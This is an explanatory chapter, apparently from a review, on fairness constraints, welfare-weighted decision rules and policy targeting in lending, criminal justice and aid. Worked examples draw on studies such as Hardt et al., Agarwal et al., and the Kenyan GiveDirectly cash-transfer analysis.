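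Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed penalties came within a percentage point of the target, while the adjustable version did so for 15 of 20 step sizes drawn from the same grid. The adjustable version had 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty that came closest to the target, and took about 5 per cent longer per run. They admit that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, so the experiment is better evidence that the adjustable version is easier to tune than that fixed penalties cannot meet the target.

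### Outcomes that no weighted sum picks

Without lotteries between models, a constraint can select a model that no penalty weight would select. Suppose a developer has three finished models, whose payoff and welfare are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If welfare has weight λ, their weighted sums are 10, 4 + 4λ and 10λ. The second model scores higher than the first only if λ is above 1.5, and higher than the third only if λ is below 0.67, so no weight selects it. The developer would select it by maximizing payoff under the constraint that welfare is at least 3.

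A coin toss between the two extreme models does better still, since it gives (5, 5) on average. This works if the developer tosses a separate coin for each of several thousand applicants, because both averages will then be close to 5. If the developer tosses once and uses the winning model for everybody, the result is (10, 0) or (0, 10). Separate tosses can also give two identical applicants different answers, which a loan officer would struggle to defend. And some requirements, such as fitting a model into a phone's memory, have to be met every time, not just on average.

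For these cases, developers can minimise the largest shortfall instead of the sum of the shortfalls. The three models fall short of an ideal of (10, 10) by (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). Their largest shortfalls are 10, 6 and 10, so developers would choose the balanced model. By varying the weight on each shortfall, developers can reach every point on the Pareto frontier, including those that cannot be reached with weighted sums.

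*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two kinds of fairness at once. The first requires that people with the same features get the same decision whatever their group, and the second that they have equally good outcomes. A training programme could admit men and women alike and still produce unequal outcomes if childcare kept more of the women from finishing. The method first finds the policies for which reducing one kind of unfairness would increase the other, and then picks the one with the highest payoff. On data from Belgian motor insurance and an entrepreneurship programme, Bian and colleagues report that the method improved both kinds of fairness for a modest loss of revenue. But because it compares payoffs only among these policies, it suits a regulator better than a bank that wants to trade fairness against payoff.

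Weighted sums can miss points on the frontier, but this may matter less in practice than in theory. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) found that, on the Adult census data, weighted sums produced a similar frontier to a search method without this flaw, though they needed more settings to cover it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), weighted sums still dominate in deep learning because the evolutionary methods that can find the missing points work poorly on large networks.

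The choice of weights can have a big effect even when the search works well. *MESD* (2026) balances predictive performance, group fairness and the fairness of a model's explanations on a German credit dataset. With weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 respectively, the gap in favourable decisions between groups was about 0.11. With weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the gap was about 0.02, even though the weight on group fairness was only 0.05 higher. The model ranked applicants about equally well in both cases. Developers should look at the outcomes a set of weights produces before defending it.

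### Separate cutoffs for each group

Threshold methods do not change the trained model. Hardt and colleagues take its scores and calculate, for each group, the shares of good and bad borrowers that every possible cutoff would approve. For equal opportunity, they pick a target share of good borrowers to approve, find the cutoff in each group that reaches it, and calculate the profit. They repeat this for other targets and keep the most profitable one.

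Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the share of bad borrowers who get loans must also match across groups, and a single cutoff per group usually cannot equalize the shares for both good and bad borrowers. The solution is to use two cutoffs in a group. Everyone above the higher cutoff gets a loan, nobody below the lower one does, and a lottery decides for those in between.

On the 2003 credit scores, a lender using a single cutoff for all races kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit. Under equal opportunity it kept 92.8 per cent, under equalized odds 80.2 and under demographic parity 69.8. Equalized odds is expensive because the lender has to judge every group no more accurately than the group whose scores predict worst.

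In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove that if the scores are accurate, no cleverer rule could satisfy the same requirements with less harm to public safety. Their setting is a court deciding whom to detain before trial. If the court must detain equal shares of each group, it protects the public best by detaining the riskiest people in each.

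The proof for equal false positive rates shows that a swap can improve any rule that isn't a cutoff within each group. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10 per cent risk of violent crime while releasing others in the same group with a 40 per cent risk. On average, nine of the ten would not have committed a violent crime. If the court releases them and detains 15 of the riskier people instead, an average of nine of those 15 would not have committed one either. The false positive rate stays the same, but the court prevents six violent crimes instead of one.

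Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is a single risk cutoff for everybody, so fairness requirements nearly always force a court to use different cutoffs for different groups. In data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that detaining equal shares of Black and White defendants would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9 per cent compared with the single cutoff. A court using the single cutoff would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of White defendants.

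To equalise approval rates in the lending example, the Lagrangian adds a bonus b to the bank's payoff for each loan in B and subtracts b for each loan in A. The cutoffs become (4 − b)/5 in B and (4 + b)/5 in A. At b = 0.25 they are 0.75 and 0.85, and the bank is indifferent between levelling up (approving one more applicant in B) and levelling down (rejecting one more in A), although the two affect applicants' welfare differently.

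Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that a bank that maximises profit under demographic parity behaves as if loans to the disadvantaged group did good and loans to the advantaged group did harm. But a person in group A with a repayment chance of 0.85 gains 0.7 from a loan. A bank that puts a weight on applicants' actual gains never has a reason to refuse that person, so it never levels down.

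### Fair classification as a series of weighted problems

Separate cutoffs require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use group membership only during training. Their method works with any learning algorithm that lets the developer give some past cases more weight than others, and the algorithm doesn't need to know anything about fairness. Each round has four steps:

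1. Give every past case a cost for approving and a cost for refusing. A wrong decision costs 1, and approvals also carry a surcharge or discount that depends on the person's group.
2. Label each case with the cheaper decision, and weight it by the difference between the two costs.
3. Train an ordinary model on the relabelled, weighted cases.
4. Measure the remaining gap between groups, and increase the surcharges and discounts if it is too large.

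Suppose the groups are the same size, and approvals currently carry a discount of 0.2 in B and a surcharge of 0.2 in A:

| Past case | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | Approve | 0.8 |
| A, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| B, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | Approve | 1.2 |
| B, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse | 0.8 |

Training now gives more weight to the people in B who repaid and less to those who defaulted. If the discount rose above 1, approving would have the lower loss even for B's defaulters, and their labels would flip. So this method also changes the data, but it keeps adjusting the changes until the rule meets the constraint.

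The rounds continue until neither a new model nor new penalties would improve the result by more than a small margin. The final rule picks at random among the models from all the rounds. A developer who doesn't want a random choice can try a grid of penalties and keep the best single model, which is practical with two groups but quickly becomes too slow with more. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It can't handle calibration or predictive parity, because those are measured among people who received the same score or decision, and that set of people changes whenever the rule does.

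Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, on American incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. It matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting the data once before training often left a substantial gap between groups, and relabelling it once often gave a worse trade-off between errors and the gap than was achievable. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed the gap but sometimes produced more errors than their method did.

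Later evidence favours thresholds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of model evaluations and found that adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model did at least as well as every other method they could test. They trace earlier contrary claims to two mistakes, comparing methods built on different underlying models and comparing methods that enforced fairness to different degrees. The second mistake probably affects the 2018 tests, which ran the new method at many levels of strictness but set thresholds for exact equality. A simulation in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) fits this explanation. The two methods gave very similar results overall, but thresholds did somewhat worse for the minority group, apparently because they did not allow a little fairness to be traded for accuracy.

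A developer who knows which group each person belongs to, and may legally use that information, should therefore try thresholds first. They are simple, and anyone can see what the rule does to each group.

### Scoring each person for profit and for welfare

In the lending example, one number p determines both the bank's payoff and the applicant's gain. Usually the two need separate predictions. Rolf and colleagues fit one model to predict how much profit a person would bring, and another to predict how much that person would benefit. They approve anyone for whom

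(1 − α) × profit score + α × welfare score ≥ 0

Both scores contain errors, which the paper shows can lower the rule's weighted total per person by at most (1 − α) times the average error in the profit score plus α times the average error in the welfare score, compared with perfect scores. If the bank's estimates of p are off by 0.05, its profit scores are off by 0.25 and its welfare scores by 0.10. At α = 0.5 the loss can't exceed 0.175 per applicant, which is about 45% of the 0.39 that the perfect rule achieves. The actual loss is often much smaller. For example, if every estimate were 0.05 too low, the bank would wrongly refuse the 60 people at 0.75 and lose about 0.04 per applicant.

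Welfare is usually harder to measure than profit, so the bound gets worse as α rises. An accurate profit score makes up for some of the noise in the welfare score if profitable people also tend to be those who benefit. If profit and welfare conflict, the noise does more damage.

One of the paper's two empirical studies concerns which abalone, a kind of shellfish, a fishery should keep. Profit depended on meat and shell size, and "welfare" on age, since taking older animals is more sustainable. The researchers trained models to predict both, using smaller and smaller samples. With 33 animals, 1 per cent of the training data, a rule that weighed both predictions still offered a useful trade-off between profit and welfare. With 16, the age predictions were so poor that giving them any weight reduced welfare. A developer with very little data on welfare might do better to leave it out of the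 rule until more data is available, and can find out by testing the predictions on cases kept back from training.

The other study used 39,817 YouTube videos. It based the profit score on the number of views and the quality score on a model's estimate of the chance that a video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory. Compared with the rule that maximised engagement, a rule with 0.1 per cent less engagement raised average quality by 1.1 per cent. At α = 0.8, raising quality by another 0.3 per cent reduced engagement by 5.2 per cent.

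The first step seems to gain a lot for a small loss, but these figures rest on the model's own quality scores. The researchers found a similar curve when they checked the figures against 541 videos labelled by people, but the quality model had been trained on those same videos. The study also treats views as fixed, though people might watch more or less if the site changed its recommendations. Another limitation is that a video without conspiracy theories can still be worthless.

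### New data, missing groups and the law

A rule that meets a fairness constraint perfectly on past cases can still break it on new ones. In the guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues prove, the possible violation typically shrinks with the square root of the number of past cases in a group, so it can be ten times as large for a group with 100 cases as for one with 10,000. Requirements that also depend on the outcome are measured on even fewer cases. Group B contains about 23 people who would default, so approving one more of them moves its false positive rate by over 4 percentage points. Penalties and thresholds have the same weakness. Developers can address it by measuring the gap on cases not used in training and aiming for a tighter limit than the one the rule has to meet.

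Some lenders have no record of their applicants' groups and guess them from names or addresses. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the standard threshold method assumes the group records are correct. Suppose the bank's guess is wrong for a random fifth of each group. Its profit-maximising rule would then seem to approve 64 per cent of A and 46 per cent of B. The bank could close this apparent gap by approving 18 more of the people at 0.75 whom it believes to be in B. About 16 of them would really be in B, so the bank would report equal treatment while the true approval rates were 72 and 56 per cent, a gap of 16 points.

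Similar errors can occur when a model trains with group records but decides without them. If B's members often speak a particular language at home, the model can learn to favour speakers of that language. The model then helps some people in A who speak the language and misses people in B who don't. The tests by Agarwal and colleagues do not show how serious this is, because every model they tested had access to the person's group when it made its decisions.

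The law often prevents a designer from using a person's group directly in a decision rule. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a bank that applied a cutoff of 0.85 to one race and 0.75 to another would risk a lawsuit. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Yet American employment guidelines include the 80 per cent rule, so an employer can have reason to worry about a gap that it may not close with separate cutoffs. Using group records only in training avoids separate cutoffs, though a court might still object that race had shaped the rule.

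A welfare weight does not raise this problem, because it does not depend on anyone's group. With λ = 1, the bank applies the same cutoff of 0.71 to everyone and approves 90 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B. The gap in approval rates falls from 30 points to 10, and B's approval rate is 89 per cent of A's, which satisfies the 80 per cent rule.

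## Learning whom to help from experiments

In the lending example, an applicant's chance of repaying also determines how much they gain from a loan on average. An aid agency can forecast which households will be poor next year, but it has no formula for calculating from that forecast how much aid would help each one. To choose well, the agency also needs to know each household's *treatment effect*, which is the household's outcome with the aid minus its outcome without it.

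Suppose aid would raise the yearly income of poor households from 50 to 60 and that of less poor households from 90 to 106. The two groups are the same size, and an agency can afford to help half of all households. If it ranks them by need, it helps the poor, even if aid would raise their income only to 51. If it ranks them by treatment effect, it helps the less poor, who gain 16 instead of 10. If it ranks them by gain in logarithmic utility, which values equal percentage gains equally, it helps the poor, because ln(60/50) is 0.182 and ln(106/90) is 0.164. But if aid raised the income of the poor only to 58, their gain in utility would be 0.148 and the agency would help the less poor.

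### Estimating what a rule would achieve

Nobody can observe the same household both with and without aid. A randomised trial gets around this by giving aid to a random subset, so that the other households show what would have happened without it. The agency can then estimate what any rule would achieve, including rules that nobody has tried, by looking only at the households whose treatment in the trial happens to match the rule:

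estimated welfare = (1/n) × sum over matching households of (outcome ÷ probability of the treatment they got)

Suppose a trial has four poor and four less poor households, and a coin toss gives aid to two of each. Under the rule "aid the poor", the households whose treatment matches the rule are the two poor ones with aid, with outcomes of 60 each, and the two less poor ones without it, with 90 each. Each household had a one-in-two chance of its treatment, so each outcome counts double, and the estimated average is (120 + 120 + 180 + 180)/8 = 75. For "aid the less poor", the matching outcomes are 50 for each poor household without aid and 106 for each less poor household with it, so the estimate is (100 + 100 + 212 + 212)/8 = 78. If the trial had given aid to only a quarter of the less poor, each aided household among them would count four times, and one lucky harvest could change the estimate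 substantially.

In 2018, the economists Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed computing this estimate for every rule on a list and choosing the rule that scores highest, a method they called *empirical welfare maximisation*. Susan Athey and Stefan Wager extended it in 2021 to non-experimental data, where the analyst has to estimate each person's chance of treatment (described in Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026, *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*).

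Athey and Wager give each household a score, which is the predicted effect of aid plus a correction based on the actual outcome. Suppose a model predicts an income of 104 with aid and 91 without, a predicted effect of 13. If the household had a one-in-two chance of aid, received it and earned 106, the correction is (106 − 104)/0.5 = 4 and the score is 17. A single score is very noisy, but in the average, errors in the outcome model tend to cancel if the treatment probabilities are right, and errors in the probabilities tend to cancel if the outcome model is right. The method still assumes that the data record everything that influenced both who got aid and how they fared. If officials favoured families who seemed hard-working and did not record that, the scores will include gains that came from hard work rather than from aid.

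### Why the list of rules has to be limited

An agency that considered every possible rule could pick one that aids exactly the kinds of household that happened to do well in the trial, and that rule would do poorly elsewhere. The agency therefore decides before looking at the results to consider only a limited class of rules, such as those of the form "aid everyone whose income is below some cutoff". Budgets, discrimination law and the need to explain the rule to applicants often limit the class anyway.

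The standard guarantee concerns *regret*, the shortfall of the learned rule against the best rule in the class. Expected regret is at most

constant × √(v/n)

where n is the number of people in the data. The constant grows with the spread of the outcomes, and with how rarely some kinds of people received one of the treatments. The number v, the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of people for whom the class can produce every possible pattern of aid and no aid.

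For income cutoffs, v is 1. The agency can set the cutoff to include or exclude any single household, but with two households at incomes of 50 and 90, it can't aid the one at 90 without also aiding the one at 50. If the agency may also choose whether to aid people above or below the cutoff, it can produce all four patterns for two households, but it can't aid only the middle one of three, so v is 2. A points score that adds up 16 characteristics with freely chosen weights has a v of 17. Its bound is about four times as large as the simple cutoff's, and the agency would need 17 times as many households to get the same bound.

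The extra flexibility may still be worthwhile, because regret is measured only against other rules in the same class. An agency can have almost no regret even when the class contains no good rule.

In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature, Opocher (2026) explains how to interpret such a bound. It covers the worst case among all the populations that the assumptions allow, and the populations that produce the worst case are often implausible. It also applies to regret averaged over all the samples the researchers could have drawn, so it is a guarantee about their method, not about the recommendation from their one sample. For many problems, theorists have proved a lower bound of the same order, which means that no other method can make worst-case regret shrink faster. In a fixed population, regret can shrink faster than the bound suggests, as Fan and colleagues note.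 Most of the theory also assumes that the agency will apply the rule to the same kind of people it studied.

### Objectives that favour the worst-off

The procedure works with other measures of welfare. The analyst can replace income with its logarithm before computing the estimates, or use an objective that depends on people's outcomes relative to one another. In 2021, Kitagawa and Tetenov proposed an *equality-minded* version that ranks people by their outcomes under each rule and gives more weight to those lower down, as the generalised Gini function does. In the usual form, the weight falls linearly from 2 for the worst-off person to 0 for the best-off.

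Fan and colleagues instead average the outcomes of the worst-off share of the population, q, and ignore everyone else:

W_q(rule) = (1/q) × ∫₀^q F⁻¹(t) dt

Here F⁻¹(t) is the outcome of the person who ranks a fraction t of the way up from the bottom once the rule is in force. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q approaches 0 it becomes maximin. These objectives rank the two aid rules differently:

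| Objective | Aid the poor | Aid the less poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 75 | 78 |
| Equality-minded welfare | 67.5 | 64 |
| Average of the worst-off half | 60 | 50 |
| Average of the worst-off 90 per cent | 73.3 | 74.9 |

The order switches when q is about 81 per cent, so an agency would aid the poor whether it cares about the bottom three-quarters or the bottom tenth.

The people worst off under a rule need not be those who started out worst off, because the rule can harm someone enough to put them at the bottom. Fan and colleagues give the example of a diabetes drug that helps people at low risk and harms some at high risk. If most patients are at low risk, a simple rule that maximises the average outcome may prescribe the drug to nearly everyone. The average outcome among the worst-off tenth would reflect the harm, but it is harder to estimate because the analyst has to find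 the cutoff for that tenth under each candidate rule.

Fan and colleagues applied the method to a large US job-training trial. Rules chosen for the bottom 25 or 30 per cent of earners performed reasonably well on a range of other welfare measures, but rules chosen for the average, or for the bottom 80 per cent, could be much worse for the bottom quarter. This suggests starting with a fairly small q when the agency is unsure, though one trial is weak evidence for a general rule.

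Even an agency unconcerned with equality might choose a small q, to protect against the rule being used in a population different from the one studied. Maximising the average of the bottom quarter is mathematically the same as maximising the overall average in the worst-case population in which no kind of person is more than four times as common as in the study. An agency might want this protection if it expects to use its rule in poorer districts than the one it studied.

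### The fairest rule that wastes nothing

In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) compare the welfare of groups, such as men and women, rather than of people at different positions in the income distribution. They measure a group's welfare by its average gain from the rule. A fairness constraint alone could be satisfied by helping nobody, since the groups' gains would then be equal, just as the bank could satisfy one by refusing every applicant. They therefore first discard every rule that another rule could improve on for one group without hurting the other. From the remaining rules, they choose the least unfair by the agency's chosen measure of unfairness.

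Suppose the agency measures unfairness by the gap between the two groups' average gains, and may hold a lottery within each group. It can still afford to help half of all households.

| Rule | Poor aided | Less poor aided | Average gain, poor | Average gain, less poor | Average gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aid the poor | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal gains | 61.5% | 38.5% | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
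| Aid the less poor | 0% | 100% | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The first step eliminates the rule that aids nobody. The other three rules all spend the full budget and pass, and the second step picks the one with equal gains. To find such a rule in real data, Viviano and Bradic take a grid of weights on the two groups and estimate the highest weighted welfare that any rule achieves at each weight. They then look for the least unfair rule that reaches one of these maxima. The search determines the weights, so officials don't have to justify a number picked in advance. In several of the cases they study, the excess unfairness of the learned rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

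The procedure puts no limit on how much total benefit may be given up for fairness, as long as somebody benefits. If aid raised poor households' income by 1 instead of 10, equal gains would require giving 94 per cent of the places to the poor, and the overall average gain would be 0.94, compared with 8 if the less poor got the aid. Both rules are on the frontier, and the procedure would choose the one with equal gains. It suits an agency whose mandate puts equality between groups ahead of total benefit. Other agencies should look at the whole frontier before committing to the procedure. Group averages can also hide individual losses, because a rule may raise women's average gain while harming some women.

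### Cash transfers in Kenya

The best evidence on how often the poorest gain the least comes from a cash programme in rural Kenya. An earlier study had measured the programme's average effects. The working paper *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) then compared the poorest households with those that gained the most. The *American Economic Review* published the final version (Haushofer and colleagues, 2025).

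The charity GiveDirectly offered money to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages of Siaya County. These made up 35 to 40 per cent of the households there. Each received 1,871 dollars, three-quarters of what an average household spends in a year, in three instalments over eight months. (All the dollar figures are adjusted for Kenyan prices; at the market exchange rate the transfer was worth about 1,000.) Surveyors returned to villages with and without the programme between 9 and 31 months after the payments were due to start, and collected usable data on 4,749 eligible households.

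Haushofer and colleagues used 16 facts from a survey before the programme, such as household size, widowhood, livestock and meals eaten the day before. From these they predicted each household's consumption per person without the transfer and the transfer's effect on its total consumption. They estimated the effects with a *causal forest*, which averages many decision trees, each built to find groups of households with different treatment effects. They trained the models on four-fifths of the households, classified the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every household had a prediction that did not use its own outcome. They ran the whole procedure with 150 random splits.

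They then compared the half with the lowest predicted consumption, the "most deprived", with the half with the largest predicted effects, the "most impacted". Only about a quarter of the most deprived half were also in the most impacted half. These are the actual averages in each group:

| Outcome | Level per person without aid, most deprived | Level per person without aid, most impacted | Effect per household, most deprived | Effect per household, most impacted |
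|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $503 | $911 | $247 | $405 |
| Assets | $53 | $336 | $154 | $188 |
| Income | $170 | $323 | $79 | $94 |

Without the transfer, people in the most deprived half consumed 45 per cent less than people in the most impacted half. Households in the most impacted half gained 64 per cent more from the transfer than those in the most deprived half. Both effects on consumption are unchanged in the published version.

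The gap in need is much better established than the gap in effects. For consumption, the researchers' preferred 95 per cent interval runs from a gain 268 dollars larger in the most impacted half to one 31 dollars smaller. A separate test does reject the hypothesis that the transfer raised every household's consumption by the same amount. For assets and income, the differences could easily be due to chance.

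Household size was the best predictor of both need and impact. The most impacted households had about six members on average and the most deprived about three, but every household got the same sum. Dividing the effects by these averages gives roughly 67 dollars per person in the most impacted half and 83 in the most deprived half. So the larger effect per household reflects the number of people sharing it, and perhaps larger families' ability to spare someone for a new venture, more than a bigger improvement in each person's life. A programme that paid per person would face a different choice. There was also little sign of a trade-off in the survey's food security index, which counts things like skipped meals and behaves like a per-person measure.

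The choice of statistical method also matters. When the researchers used ordinary regression to select households for a moderately redistributive planner, it predicted that the chosen households would gain 816 dollars on average, but they gained 354. The causal forest predicted a gain of 325 dollars for the households it chose, and they gained 443. Ordinary regression predicts incomes with and without aid separately and subtracts one from the other. If a certain kind of household in the comparison villages had an unlucky year, such households will appear both very poor and enormously helped by aid, and the trade-off between helping the poorest and helping those who gain most will seem to disappear.

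### How redistributive a planner has to be

To weigh need against impact, Haushofer and colleagues gave the planner a welfare function in which an extra dollar for someone who consumes y is worth e^(−ay). A larger a gives more weight to the poor. The planner can aid half the households, so choosing at random would cover 50 per cent of each group. The published results for consumption are below, along with how much more a dollar is worth at each a to someone who consumes 503 dollars than to someone who consumes 911.

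| a | Relative value of a dollar to the poorer person | Share of the most deprived chosen | Share of the most impacted chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 455 | 96% | 29% |

A planner who cares only about total consumption leaves out three-quarters of the most deprived. With risk aversion of a = 0.001, close to the average in a Nairobi laboratory experiment, the planner picks a mixture of the most deprived and the most impacted. To select almost only the deprived, a planner must value a dollar to the poorer person at least 21 times as much as a dollar to the richer one, whose consumption is less than double. With logarithmic utility, the planner would choose 43 per cent of the most deprived and 78 per cent of the most impacted. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting deprivation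 alone makes sense here only for a planner with "extremely redistributive" preferences.

The working paper gave quite different shares for the most redistributive planner, 36 per cent of the most deprived and 79 per cent of the most impacted, so anyone quoting the study should use the published figures. In both versions, planners with moderate preferences should consider both need and impact. This also holds under other social priorities. The researchers added extra weight for widows, estimated from how Indonesian villagers ranked their neighbours for aid. At a = 0.001, this raised the share of the most deprived from 54 to 59 per cent.

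These results apply to one large payment, over about two years, in an area where most families own land and share a religion and ethnicity. Everyone in the sample was poor enough to live under a thatched roof, so the study doesn't support giving aid to people who are well off. Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting aid by impact may deepen existing inequality, because widows and households with few working-age adults gained less. Such households may need longer or different support, and a small gain from one payment is not a good reason to stop helping them. The money also spread through the local economy, which grew by about 2.5 dollars for each dollar transferred. The researchers found no sign that these spillovers explain the pattern, but their tests were indirect. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.

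### When more places are worth more than better predictions

An agency with spare money can spend it on choosing recipients more carefully or on helping more of them. Juan Carlos Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares these two uses, treating prediction as one of several ways to raise welfare.

The Kenyan figures allow a rough estimate of what prediction is worth. If an agency has money for 50 transfers and picks recipients at random from 100 eligible households, each transfer raises household consumption by 310 dollars on average, for a total of 15,500. If it picks the 50 households with the largest predicted effects, the average is 405 dollars and the total is 20,250. To get the extra 4,750 dollars without prediction, the agency would have to make about 15 more transfers, at a cost of about 28,700 dollars. Prediction is therefore cheaper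 than extra transfers if it costs less than about 287 dollars for each of the 100 households, and a survey with 16 questions should cost far less than that.

Now suppose the help is a 10-dollar bed net and prediction improves its average effect by the same proportion. Fifteen more nets cost about 150 dollars, so prediction is worth at most 1.50 dollars per household, and the agency would do better to skip the survey and hand out more nets. In general, if targeting raises the average effect by a share g, it is worth about g times the number of places the agency already has, multiplied by the cost of a place. That value falls to zero as the agency gets closer to having a place for everyone, unless the treatment harms some people and the agency needs to know whom to exclude.

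Improving an existing model is also worth less than building the first one. Suppose the agency's 50 transfers already raise consumption by an average of 405 dollars each, and it could pay for data that would raise the average to 420. The data would add 750 dollars of consumption in total. Households still waiting would gain about 215 dollars each from a transfer, so three or four more transfers would add about as much, at a cost of about 6,500 dollars. The new data would be the better choice only if it cost less than 65 dollars per household.

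Uncertainty in the estimates, which these calculations leave out, also favours adding more places. The agency can be fairly sure of the average effect because that estimate uses the whole trial, but its estimate of what targeting adds is much less certain. An agency that has never run a trial has neither estimate, and they cannot be worked out from even an accurate forecast of need.

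## Measuring what the societal objective costs

In the lending example, equalising approval rates lowers the bank's profit by 7.5, from 52.5 to 45. The bank can calculate this loss exactly because it knows every applicant's chance of repaying. Real lenders, hospitals and agencies have to estimate their losses from incomplete data. They should also check whether their current system wastes anything they could recover without giving up something else.

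### Drawing the frontier

To see how much payoff is lost at each level of fairness, a designer can plot each possible decision rule by its payoff and unfairness, and keep only those on the Pareto frontier. Wilms and Heitz prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a cutoff to people's chances of success, set separately for each group, so the designer only has to try a fine grid of cutoffs. This requires knowing how many people in each group have each chance of success, but not who they are. An auditor could therefore draw the frontier without a model that predicts well for individuals.

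This is the bank's frontier when the gap in approval rates measures unfairness:

| Gap in approval rates | Highest possible profit |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 52.5 |
| 20 points | 50 |
| 10 points | 47.5 |
| 0 points | 45 |

Each point costs the bank 0.25, because the applicants nearest its cutoff have a chance of either 0.75 or 0.85. If the chances were spread evenly, the first steps would cost much less. Lowering a cutoff from 0.80 to 0.78 would add applicants who cost the bank an average of 0.05 each. Lowering it to 0.70 would add five times as many applicants, at an average of 0.25 each, so the total cost would be 25 times as high.

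A frontier compares rules only on the quantities on its axes. Approving 90 people in A and 80 in B leaves a gap of 10 points and earns 37.5, 10 less than the bank could earn with that gap. But this rule gives applicants a total gain of 117, more than any rule in the table, and it is on the frontier between profit and applicants' gains.

### When the fairer rule is worse for both groups

Economists have studied the case where the payoff is accuracy and unfairness is a difference in accuracy between groups. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, call the groups Red and Blue. A group's error is the average loss of its members, such as the share who get a wrong diagnosis:

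e_g = average of loss(decision, outcome) over the members of group g

One pair of errors *dominates* another if Red's error, Blue's error and the gap between them are all no larger, and at least one is smaller. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* contains every achievable pair that no other achievable pair dominates. Designers with different values would all choose from it, including those who minimise total errors, those who minimise the worse-off group's error and those who mainly want a small gap.

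The shape of the frontier depends on how well the inputs serve each group, which a designer can check by finding the rule that is best for Red and the rule that is best for Blue. Inputs are *group-balanced* if, under each group's best rule, that group's error is no higher than the other's. They are *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both rules.

Suppose that 35 of every 100 Red patients and 33 of every 100 Blue patients have a disease. A blood test detects 20 of the sick Red patients and 28 of the sick Blue ones. It also wrongly flags 15 healthy Red patients and 5 healthy Blue ones. If a hospital cannot use group membership, these three rules are all on the frontier:

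| Rule | Red's error | Blue's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone who tests positive | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Treat nobody | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Treat 1 in 11 of those who test negative, and nobody else | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |

Treating everyone who tests positive is best for both groups, and Blue has the lower error, so the inputs are skewed. The second rule's errors of (0.35, 0.33) are worse for both groups than the first rule's (0.30, 0.10), but no achievable pair dominates them, because every rule with lower errors has a larger gap. If a designer weights the two groups' errors equally, the second rule becomes the best choice once a point of the gap matters more than 1.56 times as much as a point of either group's error. Above about 4.2 times, the best choice is the third rule, which treats only people who test negative.

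Now suppose the test measures a protein whose healthy level differs between the groups. The best cutoff for Red gives errors of (0.15, 0.25), and the best for Blue gives (0.25, 0.12). These inputs are balanced, and a hospital can equalise the errors at about 0.19 by using Blue's cutoff for a random 43 per cent of patients and Red's for the rest. Liang and colleagues prove that with balanced inputs, the frontier consists only of trades in which one group gains accuracy and the other loses it. With skewed inputs, it has an extra stretch along which both errors rise while the gap shrinks. The *Journal of Political Economy* version (2026) concludes that making both groups worse off for the sake of fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed.

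"Justified" here means only that someone with a strong enough preference for equality would choose it. The objection to levelling down still applies. Moving from the first rule in the table to the second spares 15 healthy Red patients and 5 healthy Blue ones in every hundred a needless treatment, but it leaves 20 sick Red patients and 28 sick Blue ones untreated. Wrong decisions rise by 5 per hundred in Red and 23 in Blue, so neither group gains overall. Liang and colleagues reply that people disagree about such choices. In one experiment, 31 per cent of participants chose more equal payoffs over an option that would have left somebody better off and nobody worse off. Some doctors also want to remove race from clinical prediction tools, even though they accept that including it improves predictions for every group.

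The experiment shows that many people value equality for its own sake, but it does not show that a hospital may impose worse results on patients who have not agreed to them. The theorem narrows the disagreement, because with balanced inputs even a committed egalitarian has no reason to accept worse results for both groups. It also suggests that skewed inputs could be remedied by finding a test that works better for Red.

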